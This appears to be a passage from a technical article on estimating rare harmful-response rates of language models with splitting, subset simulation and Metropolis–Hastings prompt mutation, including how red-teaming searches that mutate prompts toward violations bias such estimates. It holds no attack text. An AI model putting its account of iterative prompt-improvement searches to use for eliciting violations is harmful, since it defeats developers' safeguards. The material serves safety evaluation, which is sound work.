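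L'Ecuyer and colleagues describe a steadier alternative called *fixed effort*. The evaluator decides how many conversations to run at each stage, and the program makes enough copies to reach that number. The estimate is the product of the shares of conversations that pass each stage. Fixed effort keeps the number of conversations from growing out of control, but the program has to finish each stage and store all its transcripts before starting the next. With a fixed R, it can follow one conversation and its copies to the end and then discard them.

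Cérou and Guyader's adaptive version runs a batch of paths to the end and records the highest point each one reached. It keeps the highest paths, restarts the others from the height of the best one it discarded, and repeats until enough paths reach the target. They tested it on a randomly moving particle with a strong downward drift, whose exact chance of climbing from 1 to 12 before falling to 0 is known to be about 2.4 in ten billion. With 20,000 paths, the estimate was within about 5% of that value. Direct simulation would have needed about four billion paths to produce one success on average.

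### Finished prompts and unfinished conversations

In what researchers call the *static* setting, a finished prompt with one response has a single score and no later turns to rerun. The program can find other prompts above the same level only by changing the prompt and checking the result. These mutations must be invariant, and many of them will fail the check.

In the *dynamic* setting, a conversation is still under way when it reaches a level. Every continuation from that point has reached the level too, because it shares the turns that got there. The program therefore doesn't need to check or reject continuations, or use a Markov chain. Each continuation also takes less computation, because the program reuses the shared turns.

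Branching can't change anything that happened before the branch point. Beck and Zuev note that in engineering simulations, the copies have to keep their parent's uncertain parameters, such as the stiffness of a building. In a conversation, they keep the opening message. If the violation depends mostly on a rare opening, ten continuations of each common opening will reveal little about it, so the estimate depends on whether the first batch happens to include the rare one. Subset simulation can change the opening itself. A hybrid method in structural engineering uses Markov chains for the uncertain parameters and branching for what happens afterwards.

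A single reply can also take a conversation's score from below level 1 to above level 3, and several conversations can have exactly the same highest score. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2018) shows that an adaptive program has to handle such ties correctly to avoid bias. The paper covers any process that moves in separate steps, including a model writing a response one token at a time. An evaluator could therefore, in principle, estimate the per-prompt rate, v(x), by branching half-written responses to a single prompt, provided that the judge can score incomplete responses.

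### Why a pass/fail verdict isn't enough

If the judge only labels each response as a violation or not, the only available level is the violation itself. The product then has one factor, P(violation), and the identity reduces to p = p.

The first batch would probably stall the run. At a true rate of 0.00024, a batch of 1,000 prompts contains no violations 79% of the time. All 1,000 prompts then tie at zero, so the program has no top tenth to keep. Mutating 100 of them picked at random would only sample the reference distribution again, with prompts that resemble one another. If the batch contained one violation, mutating that prompt would leave the estimate of p at one in 1,000.

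Coarse scores cause a milder version of the problem. If 300 of 1,000 prompts tie at the cutoff, the score can't separate exactly 100 of the 1,000 from the rest. Eshra and colleagues warn that ties can bias their estimates, even though their score is a token count, which can take thousands of values.

An evaluator can keep a strict yes-or-no definition of a violation and still rank the near misses, for example by giving every violation the top score and ranking all other responses by a classifier's estimate of how harmful they are. This guarantees that the levels are nested, but the ranking helps only if mutating or continuing high-ranked responses leads to violations more often than starting over.

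## When mutating a prompt counts as sampling

Subset simulation needs invariant mutations, which leave the reference distribution above the current level unchanged. Suppose a very large population contains only prompts above the level, in the same proportions as in the reference distribution. The search mutates each prompt once and restores the old one if the mutation falls below the level. Individual entries will change, but if the mutations are invariant, each prompt will be as common as before, and the search can estimate p by multiplying its shares. If some prompts become more common, the search is only an attack and can't estimate p this way.

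Wang and colleagues rely on the same condition in their analysis of jailbreak estimates. The share measured at a level is unbiased if the chain starts out following the restricted distribution and keeps following it.

### Detailed balance and the acceptance rule

Nobody can check the proportions of every possible prompt at once. Evaluators use a stricter condition that involves only two prompts at a time. Let π(x) be the probability of the prompt x under the reference distribution, and let K(x → y) be the probability that one step of the chain goes from x to y. *Detailed balance* requires that, for every pair of prompts above the level,

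π(x) × K(x → y) = π(y) × K(y → x).

In a population with the right mix of prompts, the left side is proportional to the number of entries that change from x to y in one step, and the right side to the number that change from y to x. If the two sides are equal for every pair of prompts, no prompt becomes more or less common.

Few mutators satisfy this by themselves. The *Metropolis–Hastings* rule, which dates from papers of 1953 and 1970, repairs them by turning down some of their suggestions. Let q(y | x) be the probability that the mutator turns x into y. If y scores at or above the level, the program accepts it with probability

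min{1, [π(y) × q(x | y)] / [π(x) × q(y | x)]}.

Otherwise it keeps x and records it again. The flow from x to y is then the smaller of π(x) × q(y | x) and π(y) × q(x | y). The flow from y to x is the smaller of the same two numbers, so the two flows are equal. Only the ratio of π(y) to π(x) matters, so the evaluator doesn't need to know how likely a prompt is to reach the level.

*MCMC algorithms for Subset Simulation* (Papaioannou, Betz and colleagues, 2015) splits the rule into two steps. The program first accepts or rejects y using the fraction alone, and only then checks the level. For language models this order saves money, because the fraction doesn't depend on the response, so the program queries the target model only with mutations that pass the first step.

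### The thirtyfold error

The mutator in the four-score example raises the score of half the copies by one and never lowers a score. The table shows how one round of mutation changes an initially correct population above level 1. For simplicity, it treats all prompts with the same score as one prompt. The last column is the estimate of p after the mutator has also refilled the population above level 2.

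| Mutator | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Share scoring 2 or more | Estimate of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (correct mix) | 900 | 90 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Raises half the copies | 450 | 495 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.030 |
| Lowers half the copies | 945 | 50 | 5 | 0.055 | 0.00025 |
| Up or down, with Metropolis–Hastings | 900 | 90 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The second row shows the thirtyfold error from the toy search. The error grows with the number of times the program mutates each copy per round. With two mutations, the estimate rises to 0.066, and with more it approaches 0.1, a hundred times the true rate.

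A mutator can also make the estimate too low. A paraphrasing tool that tends to make prompts blander would behave like the mutator in the third row, where the estimate is a quarter of the true rate.

The mutator in the last row proposes a prompt that scores one higher or one lower, with equal probability. For 450 of the 900 prompts that score 1, it proposes a prompt that scores 2. A score of 2 is a tenth as likely as a score of 1 under the reference distribution, so the program accepts a tenth of those proposals, and 45 prompts move up. For 45 of the 90 prompts that score 2, the mutator proposes a prompt that scores 1, and the program accepts every proposal, so 45 prompts move down. Between scores 2 and 3, five prompts move each way.

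The same rule would reject every increase the upward mutator proposes, because the mutator never turns a 2 back into a 1 and so q(x | y) is zero. The population would keep the right mix, but it would consist of copies of the survivors.

### Asking a language model for a better prompt

Many red-teaming programs use a language model to improve prompts that came close to causing a violation. This model is a more capable version of the upward mutator. A good improver often turns a weak prompt x into a strong prompt y and almost never turns y back into x. Correcting for this asymmetry requires the four probabilities π(x), π(y), q(y | x) and q(x | y). Suppose x and y are equally likely under the reference distribution, and the improver turns x into y once in 1,000 tries but y into x only once in a billion. The program should then accept one such improvement in a million. The correction makes the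 search valid, but it rejects nearly all of these improvements.

A neutral request to paraphrase works better because the reverse step, from the paraphrase back to the original, is less improbable. *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (2023) uses an open language model, Flan-T5-XXL, to paraphrase a sentence, then computes the probability of each version given the other. The paper notes that a strict guarantee would still need a proof of conditions such as detailed balance. *IsingFormer* (2025), which uses a learned model to suggest states of a physical system, shows on a five-spin system that an acceptance rule without the forward and reverse probabilities breaks detailed balance.

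Whether an evaluator can obtain the four numbers depends on the reference distribution and the rewriter. If the reference distribution is a language model with readable token probabilities, π(x) and π(y) are easy to compute. They aren't easy to compute for a collection of logged conversations, because most prompts appear only once and a mutated prompt usually doesn't appear at all. With an open-weight rewriter, the evaluator can sum the log-probabilities of x's tokens given y as input, and of y's tokens given x. Many commercial interfaces don't provide log-probabilities for text the user supplies.

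Attack programs often use a rewriter that reasons before it answers. The probability of its final text is then a sum over all the reasoning it might have produced, which nobody can compute exactly. Attack programs also often give the rewriter the whole history of earlier attempts and scores, so its suggestion doesn't depend on x alone and q(y | x) isn't well defined.

Single-word edits keep the arithmetic manageable. *CGMH* (2018) picks a word at random and, with equal probability, replaces it, deletes it or inserts another beside it. *BayesPrompt* (2026) applies similar edits to questions and draws the new word from a language model. If that model is also the reference distribution and it draws a replacement word based only on the words before it, the fraction reduces to the probability of the rest of the prompt after the new word, divided by its probability after the old one. The program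 therefore tends to accept a new word when the rest of the prompt still reads naturally after it.

### Keeping the opening and regenerating the rest

The simplest valid mutation for text requires a prompt generator that writes from left to right and defines the reference distribution, but it doesn't require any probabilities.

1. Fix a position in advance, such as the end of the tenth token.
2. Keep the prompt up to that position and delete the rest.
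3. Have the same generator, with the same settings, write a new ending.
4. Send the new prompt to the target model. Accept it if the response scores at or above the level, and otherwise enter the old prompt again.

To see why this works, call the opening a, the old ending b and the new ending b′. The generator produces the old prompt with probability P(a) × P(b | a) and then replaces its ending with probability P(b′ | a), so the flow from old to new is

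P(a) × P(b | a) × P(b′ | a).

Swapping b and b′ doesn't change this product, so the flow is the same in both directions. The Metropolis–Hastings fraction is therefore 1, and a proposal can be rejected only for failing to meet the level.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies the same mutation to responses while holding the prompt fixed. Physicists call this transition path sampling. It only requires a model that can continue a given opening, so it also works with closed models through an interface, as *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) points out.

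With a fixed cut, the first ten tokens never change within a chain, so the population contains only the openings its surviving prompts started with. A random cut avoids this but can introduce an error. If the program picks the cut uniformly along the prompt, it chooses a particular position with probability 1/20 in a 20-token prompt and 1/40 in a 40-token prompt. Without a correction, long prompts would become overrepresented in proportion to their length. Dorman and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the fraction by the old length divided by the new one, so a change from 20 tokens to 40 passes the first step half the time. Drawing the cut from the same range of positions for every prompt also avoids the problem.

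For the probabilities to cancel, the new ending has to be sampled from the reference distribution. They no longer cancel if the generator's temperature is raised or it is told to be more provocative. Another model can write the ending, as *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) allows, but the program must then compute the probability of the old and new endings under both models.

An evaluator whose reference distribution is a log of real traffic has no generator, but can still move between logged prompts. The program could link each prompt to similar ones in the log, pick one of these neighbours at random, and use the acceptance rule to correct for prompts with many neighbours. This leaves the log's distribution unchanged, but it never produces a prompt that isn't already in the log.

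### Mutating the numbers behind a prompt

Some generators turn a list of random numbers into a prompt by a fixed procedure, so the program can mutate the numbers instead of the words. Eshra and colleagues start from 200 independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The acceptance rule is easy to apply because the reference distribution of the numbers is known exactly.

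Eshra and colleagues use the component-wise Metropolis sampler that Au and Beck designed for subset simulation. For each number u in the list, the program suggests a new value u′ from an interval centred on u. It accepts u′ with probability

min{1, e^((u² − u′²)/2)},

and otherwise keeps u. A change from 1.5 to 1.0 always succeeds, because values near zero are more common. A change from 1.0 to 1.5 succeeds 54% of the time. Once the program has gone through the whole list, it builds the prompt, queries the target model and accepts or rejects the whole list according to the level. The interval is symmetric, so the two q's cancel. The numbers are also independent, so updating each one correctly leaves the distribution of the whole list correct.

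Accepting or rejecting new values for all 200 numbers together would also be valid, but useless in practice. If the program added an independent standard normal step to every number, the sum of their squares would rise by about 200 on average. A typical suggestion would then be about e¹⁰⁰ times less probable than the current list, so the program would almost never accept one.

Papaioannou and colleagues propose a simpler sampler that avoids rejections in the first step. For each number u, the program draws a fresh standard normal number ε and sets

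v = ρ × u + √(1 − ρ²) × ε,

where ρ, between 0 and 1, controls how closely the new value follows the old one. With ρ at 0.8, v is 0.8 times the old value plus 0.6 times the fresh one. The program then builds the prompt and accepts it if the response reaches the level.

This is valid because, before the level check, v has the same distribution as u, with mean 0 and variance ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1. The pair is also symmetric, as detailed balance requires, so someone who saw many pairs of u and v couldn't tell which had come first.

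The two samplers are closely related. Au and Patelli (2016), in *Rare event simulation in finite-infinite dimensional space*, represent each random number by many hidden ones and apply the component-wise sampler to those. As the number of hidden variables approaches infinity, this method becomes the sampler with ρ. Papaioannou and colleagues find that the two samplers perform similarly when there are many variables.

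Retrying after a rejection, instead of repeating the old entry, changes the distribution even in the first step. Papaioannou and colleagues examine a published variant that keeps drawing until a suggestion passes the first step, and its output visibly differs from the target distribution even for a single truncated normal variable. Retrying at the level check can distort the distribution more. If half of one prompt's mutations pass and only 5% of another's do, the first prompt would in the long run be overrepresented tenfold relative to the second. Delayed rejection is a valid version that allows a second try, with an acceptance probability that accounts for the first failure.

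### When the target model answers at random

With ordinary sampling, the same prompt can pass a level on one try and fail on the next, so each entry in the chain has to include both the prompt and the response it produced. If the judge is also random, the entry has to include its score too.

The mutations carry over with little change. The program mutates the prompt, draws one new response, and accepts or rejects the two together. The response comes from the target model's distribution, so its probability cancels in the fraction. The program can also keep the prompt and draw a new response, which replaces the old one if it reaches the level.

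Statisticians do something similar when they can compute only a noisy estimate of a probability. They include the noise in the chain's state, and *Information-Computation Inversion in Pseudo-Marginal MCMC* (2026) proves that the chain on this extended state satisfies detailed balance.

Many attack programs treat a recorded score differently, and each shortcut changes the quantity they estimate. In the earlier population of 1,000 equally likely prompts, two produce a violation half the time, 100 do so 2% of the time and the rest never do, so the violation rate is 0.3%.

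- Suppose the program queries every violating prompt again and keeps only those that violate twice, to weed out flukes. It then estimates the average of v(x)², which is 0.054%. The flukes it removes are a real part of the violation rate.
- Suppose the program queries each prompt five times and records the highest score. It then estimates the chance of at least one violation in five tries, which is about 1.2%.

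Both figures are valid probabilities if the evaluator applies the same procedure to every prompt from the first batch onward. The state then has to include all the responses, and each entry takes two or five queries. Applying the procedure unevenly is worse. For example, a program might re-query the old prompt whenever a mutation fails and keep the better score. Prompts whose mutations often fail would then get more attempts than others, and the result wouldn't correspond to any fixed number of attempts.

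Eshra and colleagues define their probability for greedy decoding but ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the providers' default random sampling. Their estimates for these two models can still be violation rates, over prompts and responses together, as long as each retained prompt kept its original response and score.

### Small steps and large ones

Any valid mutation keeps the proportions right, whatever its size. The size determines how much the program learns from each query.

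If one prompt in 1,000 reaches a level and the program regenerates the whole prompt each time, it is sampling directly again, and about one of 900 new prompts will pass. The population will consist almost entirely of 100 survivors repeated about ten times each. If the program changes only the last word, most mutations may pass, but the population will still be 100 families of near-identical prompts. Both populations contain far less information than 1,000 independent prompts, which makes the estimate less precise.

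In the correlated sampler, ρ sets the step size. Papaioannou and colleagues tested the sampler on engineering problems with 100 random variables and found that it worked best when the program accepted about 44% of its suggestions. Earlier work they cite found little difference between 30% and 50%. They also describe a version that adjusts ρ during the run, after every ten chains or so, which beat the fixed version in all four of their test problems. It takes the survivors in random order so that no group systematically gets larger steps. These numbers come from smooth engineering models, and prompts may behave differently, since changing one word can turn a refusal into a violation.

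For text, the cut position has the same role as ρ. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) lets the user choose the distribution of the cut, so the program can favour short or long rewrites. A program can also mix small and large steps, for instance by tossing a coin before each mutation. The mixture is valid if each type of step is valid and the coin doesn't depend on the current prompt. Choosing small steps only for high-scoring prompts would make some changes more likely in one direction than the other, and the acceptance rule would have to correct for that.

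### Using the log of an invalid search

Most existing red-teaming logs come from mutators that break the condition, and the logs usually lack the records needed to correct for this. Even so, if the first-round prompts were drawn independently from the reference distribution, that round is still a valid direct sample, and it also gives the share of prompts above each level. If the search began from a hand-picked list of harmful requests, the first-round results apply only to that list.

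The evaluator may also be able to recover part of the second round, whose prompts are the first mutations of survivors that still had the right mix. If the log includes the failed mutations and the evaluator can compute π and q for each pair, they can apply the Metropolis–Hastings rule afterwards, restoring the old prompt wherever the program should have rejected the new one. This gives a valid estimate of the second share. The correction rarely works for later rounds, because the search kept mutating prompts that a valid chain would never have accepted.

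The later finds are still real failures, so developers can fix them and test new versions of the model against them. An evaluator can also measure the violation rate v(x) of any prompt x among them by sending it again many times. The measurement should exclude the original response, because the search selected it for being bad.

If the evaluator can compute π(x), summing π(x) × v(x) over the distinct prompts in the list gives their exact contribution to the violation rate p, and so a lower bound on p. This bound is usually tiny unless the prompts are very short, because even a very typical 40-token prompt has a tiny probability.

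The log is most useful for planning a proper run. Its scores show where to set the levels and whether near misses tend to lead to violations, and the finds show which kinds of prompt the new run should be able to reach. The evaluator can reuse a valid first round as the new run's first population and run only the later levels. The new chains should start from the survivors of that round, not from the search's best finds. Chains that start from those finds sample some kinds of prompt in the wrong proportions at first, and they will never correct this if their mutations can't leave that cluster of prompts.

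## When the estimate is unbiased and when it is not

An unbiased estimate, such as the one from direct sampling, is right on average over many independent runs, but a single result can still be far off. If p is 0.00024 and each run samples 1,000 prompts, 79% of direct-sampling runs find no violations and give an estimate of zero. The other runs give an estimate of at least 0.001, which is more than four times p.

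The main benefit of an unbiased estimate is that evaluators can expect the average of independent runs to approach p, whereas the average of biased runs settles on a wrong value. Unbiasedness also gives a lower limit on p. A nonnegative estimate with mean p can exceed 20p in at most 5% of runs, so an evaluator can be 95% confident that p is at least a twentieth of the estimate. Unbiasedness gives no matching upper limit, because a method that returns zero nearly every time can still be unbiased.

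### Levels fixed in advance

If the evaluator fixes the levels before the run and the mutations are invariant, the product of the shares is unbiased for any population size N. We can see why by giving every prompt in the first batch a weight of 1/N and following the total weight on one prompt, x.

1. **First batch.** Each of the N draws is x with probability π(x), so the expected weight on x is π(x).
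2. **Cut.** The program removes every prompt below the level. If x is above it, the weight on x stays the same.
3. **Refill.** The program picks N copies at random from the survivors and divides the survivors' total weight equally among them. In any one run x may gain or lose weight, but on average it keeps what it had.
4. **Mutation.** Weight moves between prompts. Because the expected weights match the reference distribution and the mutations are invariant, x gains as much as it loses on average.

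Steps 2 to 4 repeat at each level. At the end, the expected weight on each violating prompt is still its probability under the reference distribution, so the expected total over all violations is p. The total in any run is the product of the shares, since each cut multiplies the remaining weight by the share that passed.

The estimate can be unbiased even if the mutations barely change the prompts. A mutator that never changed anything would still give an unbiased estimate, although all the information would come from the first batch. The prompts can also be correlated, as copies of one survivor are, because the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on whether its terms are correlated.

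The refill must not favor any survivor. If 130 prompts survive and the program needs 1,000 entries, it can give each survivor seven places, which leaves 90. Those should go to survivors picked at random, because giving them to the highest scorers would push the estimate up.

Sometimes no prompt reaches the next level, and the run ends with zero remaining weight. Its estimate is then zero, and the evaluator has to include that zero in the average.

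### Levels set from the scores

Step 2 of the argument fails if each level is set at the top tenth of the current population, because whether x survives then depends on the other prompts in the batch.

The program records a share of exactly 0.1 at each level, but the true share of prompts above the level varies from run to run. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.09 or 0.11. When it is 0.09, violations are more common among the prompts above the level than they would be at 0.1, and the final estimate is too high by a factor of 0.1/0.09, or 1.111. When it is 0.11, the factor is 0.909, so the estimate is too low. The two factors average 1.010, so the estimate is 1% too high on average, even though the true share averages 0.1.

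Where the program puts the level in the gap between the lowest survivor and the highest discarded prompt also matters at this scale. The table applies when scores never tie and the program can refill the population with fresh, independent draws from above the level. The percentages are for k = 100, where k is the number of prompts the program keeps.

| Position of the level | Average error per level |
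|---|---|
| At the lowest surviving score | 1/(k − 1), or 1% too high |
| Halfway, as in Beck and Zuev's version | About 1/(2k), or 0.5% too high |
| At the highest discarded score | None |

The last row agrees with *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms in an Idealized Case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014), which proves that, with exact draws, the adaptive estimate is unbiased no matter how many entries the program replaces at each step. Adaptive levels therefore don't necessarily cause bias by themselves.

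Real mutations produce copies that resemble their parents, and the parents' scores helped to set the level, so the bias also depends on the mutator and its sign is harder to predict. According to Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber's *Simulation and Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and Extreme Probabilities* (2011), the bias still shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Tuning the size of the mutations on the same population can add another small bias for the same reason.

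The random error is usually much larger. For levels that pass a share p₀, Guyader and colleagues give the squared relative error as approximately

(1/N) × [(1 − p₀)/p₀] × [log p / log p₀].

The relative error is 18% when N is 1,000, p₀ is 0.1 and p is 0.00024. The halfway rule's bias over three levels is about 1.5%, which is too small to notice in a single run.

The bias matters more when an evaluator averages many runs. Over 100 such runs, the random error falls to 1.8% but the bias stays at 1.5%. A single run with N = 100,000 would take the same number of model calls and reduce the bias to about 0.015%. Setting the levels from a separate trial run removes the bias.

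Evaluators lose little precision by setting levels adaptively. In *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, Cérou and Guyader (2014) prove that for large N the adaptive method is as precise as one with optimally placed fixed levels.

### Replacing one prompt at a time

Guyader and colleagues also analyse a version, the *last-particle* method, that moves the level by the smallest possible step. They tested it on digital watermarks, where a disc player must almost never mistake an unmarked file for a marked one. For prompts, the method works as follows.

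1. Draw N prompts from the reference distribution and score the responses.
2. Discard the prompt with the lowest score. Replace it with a fresh draw from the reference distribution restricted to higher scores.
3. Repeat until every prompt in the population is a violation. If this took J replacements, the estimate is (1 − 1/N)ᴶ.

Each replacement contributes a factor of (N − 1)/N, the share of the population that survived it.

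To find the average of the estimate, convert each score to −log of the probability that a random prompt scores higher. On this scale, the scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, whatever the judge's original scale, and violations begin at −log p. The lowest of N such scores is 1/N on average. The exponential distribution has no memory, so after each replacement the population looks like a new batch that starts from the discarded score, and the next gap is also 1/N on average. The number of replacements needed to reach −log p therefore follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent random arrivals, with mean λ = −N log p. The average estimate is

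Σⱼ (1 − 1/N)ʲ × e^(−λ) × λʲ/j! = e^(−λ) × e^(λ(1 − 1/N)) = e^(−λ/N) = p.

With N at 100 and p at 0.00024, the method takes about 833 replacements, and its relative error is 29%. Small changes to the calculation make the estimate biased. With these numbers, replacing (1 − 1/N)ᴶ with the approximation e^(−J/N) makes the average estimate 4% too high. Averaging the logarithms of many estimates and converting back gives a result 4% too low.

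Guyader and colleagues call this version idealised because nobody can draw exact samples from above an arbitrary score. In practice, the program copies a random survivor and mutates the copy until it barely resembles its parent. With ten mutations per replacement, the example would take up to 8,430 model calls. In the watermarking tests, the practical version's results matched the theory for the idealised one.

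The proof also requires continuous scores, so that two prompts never tie. A judge that gives whole-number ratings violates this condition.

### Branching conversations

A program that branches unfinished conversations can set levels adaptively and still give an unbiased estimate, even without idealised draws. Bréhier and colleagues prove this in their 2018 paper on step-by-step processes for any score function, any number N of conversations, and any minimum number k discarded per step.

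The reason is that the program can set each level using only the parts of the transcripts it has already read. It can be treated as if it raised the level slowly and read each transcript only as far as the first turn that scores above it. It can then detect when k conversations have fallen short without using how high the others will go. The continuations it writes for the copies are fresh draws from the ordinary process. From one step to the next, the expected final estimate, given everything read so far, stays the same on average. A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and its average at the end equals its average at the start, which is p. A finished prompt has no unread part of this kind, and the theorem doesn't cover subset simulation with Markov chains.

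The theorem imposes rules that are easy to break in code:

- The program discards every conversation whose highest score is at or below the level, even if that is more than k. If it discards K, the factor is (N − K)/N.
- Each copy branches from the first turn at which its parent scored strictly above the level.
- If every conversation ties at the level, none is left to copy. The run ends, and if none has reached a violation, the estimate is zero.
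- The choice of level and the decision to stop depend only on what the conversations did up to that level.

The run must also be certain to end, and either the number of steps must have a fixed limit or the weights of all conversations, including discarded ones, must always add up to 1. The standard algorithm meets the condition on the weights.

Copying creates ties even when the score is continuous. Suppose a conversation first passes the level at turn five with a score of 6.2 and never scores higher. A copy that branches at turn five starts with the same 6.2. If its later turns score lower, it has exactly the same highest score as its parent. Repeated copying can give every conversation in the population that same highest score, and the run then dies out.

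Bréhier and colleagues measured the effect of mishandling these ties in the code. They simulated a particle that starts at 1 and moves in random steps with a downward drift, and estimated its chance of rising above 1.9 before falling below 0.1. They ran each version of the algorithm six million times in two settings.

| Version | Average estimate, easier setting | Average estimate, rarer setting |
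|---|---|---|
| Correct algorithm, 100 paths | 0.00036 | 1.2 in ten billion |
| Discards one path per step, even when several tie | 0.00017 | 1.4 in a trillion |
| As above, and also lets copies branch at the level itself | 0.00033 | 0.6 in ten billion |

In the rarer setting, the first careless version's estimate was 86 times too low. Both careless versions can stay at the same level for several steps, and each extra step lowers the estimate. The correct algorithm's average estimate was nearly the same with 10 to 200 paths, and in the easier setting it agreed with the estimate from 600 million direct simulations.

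The researchers deliberately chose large time steps. With smaller steps, ties become rare and the bias disappears. This fix doesn't work for conversations, because a turn is a large step that can't be made arbitrarily small.

The paper also describes a variant that prevents these ties. Each copy branches one step earlier, and the program redraws the crossing step until it lands above the level, so parent and copy cross at different scores. For a conversation, this means regenerating a turn several times. The variant only works if the judge's scores are fine-grained enough that two separate turns almost never get the same score.

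### Ties on a ten-point scale

Many judges rate responses from 1 to 10, so hundreds of prompts can share a score. Suppose 180 of 1,000 prompts score 4 or more, and 70 of those score 5 or more. A program that keeps the top 100 takes those 70 plus 30 of the 110 that scored exactly 4. The lowest-scoring prompt it keeps and the highest-scoring prompt it discards both scored 4, so the halfway rule sets the level at 4. The program records a share of 10% and then accepts any mutation that scores 4 or more, although the true share at or above that level is 18%.

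If the same thing happens at three levels, the estimate is too low by a factor of 1.8³, or 5.8. A larger population doesn't help, because the error comes from recording the wrong share.

A poor mutator, one that barely changes the prompts, can hide the mistake. Among the 100 survivors, 70% score 5 or more, but the correct figure for prompts above the level is 39%. With a poor mutator, this excess of high scorers raises the later shares and offsets the error. A good mutator restores the correct mix, so the estimate shows the full 5.8-fold error.

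The opposite mistake makes the estimate too high. If the program keeps only the 70 prompts that score 5 or more but still records that it kept 10%, three such levels inflate the estimate by a factor of 2.9.

The simplest remedy is to fix the levels at whole ratings in advance, keep every prompt that reaches the level, and record the share that passed. In the example, the share is 18% if the level is 4 and 7% if it is 5. The earlier argument for fixed levels then applies exactly, however many prompts tie.

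An evaluator who wants to keep exactly a tenth can break ties at random. The program gives every entry a random number between 0 and 1 and uses it to rank entries with equal ratings. Keeping 30 of the 110 prompts rated 4 puts the cutoff at about 0.73. Each entry keeps its number, and each mutated prompt gets a new one. The program accepts a mutated prompt if it is rated at least 5, or if it is rated 4 and its number is above the cutoff. The true share above the level is then close to the recorded 10%. But the random numbers don't indicate which tied prompts are closer to a violation, so the extra levels use model calls without guiding the search. A judge with a finer scale would be more useful.

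### Early stopping and missing runs

Red-teaming programs often stop when they find a violation, which is sensible for finding bugs but distorts an estimate of the violation rate. If an evaluator samples directly until the first violation, on draw T, and reports 1/T, the average result is p × log(1/p)/(1 − p), where p is the true violation rate. When p is 0.00024, that is about eight times the true rate. The evaluator can remove the bias by waiting for the second violation and reporting 1/(T − 1), where T is now the draw that produced the second violation. More generally, an evaluator who stops at the r-th violation can report (r − 1)/(T − 1).

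Splitting has a similar problem if the program finishes each population but reports a result from the first one that contains any violation. Take N at 1,000 and p at 0.00024 again, with fixed levels that each pass a tenth of prompts, and suppose the program can draw exactly from above each level. The first batch gives an unbiased estimate only if zeros count. Under this rule, a zero doesn't count, because the program goes on to the next population and tries again. It does so 79% of the time after the first batch, and 7% of runs contain no violation in the second population either. The average estimate is therefore

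p × (1 + 0.787 + 0.071),

or 86% too high. The evaluator can avoid this by always continuing to the final level, whether or not violations appear earlier.

Leaving out failed runs causes the same kind of error. Suppose three fixed levels each pass a tenth of prompts, the third level being the violation itself, and the evaluator uses only 20 prompts per population. About 32% of runs die out, and averaging only the rest gives a result that is 48% too high. The error is the same if the program quietly restarts failed runs until one succeeds, or if a team publishes estimates only for models in which it found a violation. With 1,000 prompts per population, such runs almost never die out.

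Evaluators can catch most of these mistakes without querying a language model. They can run the same code several hundred times on an artificial population with a known violation rate, such as the four-score example, and compare the average estimate with the true rate. For real conversations, where p is unknown, Bréhier and colleagues suggest changing the score function or the number of copies and checking that the average estimates agree. The averages should agree if the code is correct, but confirming this can take many runs because a poor score function can make an unbiased estimate look biased in a small sample.

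## How much the estimate varies, and when plain counting is better

The run that estimated 24 violations per 100,000 prompts could easily have returned 17 or 31 with different random draws. For splitting, the square of the relative error is approximately a sum with one term per level:

Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)(1 + gᵢ)/(pᵢN).

Here pᵢ is the share that passes level i, N is the population size, and gᵢ measures how similar the mutated entries are. The formula comes from the paper that introduced subset simulation, *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation*.

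We can derive it by writing each measured share as pᵢ(1 + eᵢ), where eᵢ is its relative error in one run. The estimate is then p(1 + e₁)(1 + e₂)…, which is close to p(1 + e₁ + e₂ + …) when the errors are small. If the errors at different levels are uncorrelated, their variances add. For N independent prompts, the variance of eᵢ is (1 − pᵢ)/(pᵢN), which is the direct-sampling formula applied to one level.

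The factor 1 + gᵢ corrects for the fact that mutated prompts resemble their parents. In a chain of ten entries, let rₖ be the correlation between the pass-or-fail results of entries k steps apart. Then

g = 2 × Σₖ (1 − k/10) × rₖ, with k running from 1 to 9.

If the results are unrelated, g is 0. If all ten entries always pass or fail together, g is 9, and 1,000 entries are only as informative as 100 independent ones. Beck and Zuev give about 3 as typical of well-tuned engineering problems, which makes 1,000 entries equivalent to 250 independent ones. An evaluator can estimate the correlations from the run's own chains.

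The table applies the formula to the run of 3,700 calls. The first batch consists of independent draws, so its g is always 0.

| Population | Share that passes | Term if g = 0 | Term if g = 3 after the first batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 0.10 | 0.0090 | 0.0090 |
| Above level 1 | 0.10 | 0.0090 | 0.0360 |
| Above level 2 | 0.10 | 0.0090 | 0.0360 |
| Above level 3 | 0.24 | 0.0032 | 0.0127 |
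| Sum | | 0.0302 | 0.0937 |
| Relative error (square root) | | 0.17 | 0.31 |

An evaluator might try to lower g by making five mutations for each new entry. That would take 14,500 calls and, at best, reduce the relative error to 0.17. Using the same number of calls on larger populations, with one mutation per entry and g still at 3, would reduce it to 0.15. Larger mutations require no extra calls, and Zuev, Beck and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities*, found that g rises very steeply as the steps shrink towards zero. If the best step size is unknown, a step that is too large does less harm than one that is too small.

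### When the levels are correlated

The sum assumes that an error at one level says nothing about the error at the next. In practice, the survivors of each level start the next level's chains, so an unusual group of survivors can distort several shares in the same direction. Papaioannou and colleagues warn that the simple sum usually understates the true error. Their fuller formula adds a term for every pair of levels, weighted by the correlation between the two errors. If all these correlations equal 1, their highest possible value, the relative errors themselves add up instead of their squares. For the run above with g = 3, that gives

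0.09 + 0.19 + 0.19 + 0.11 = 0.59 (before rounding).

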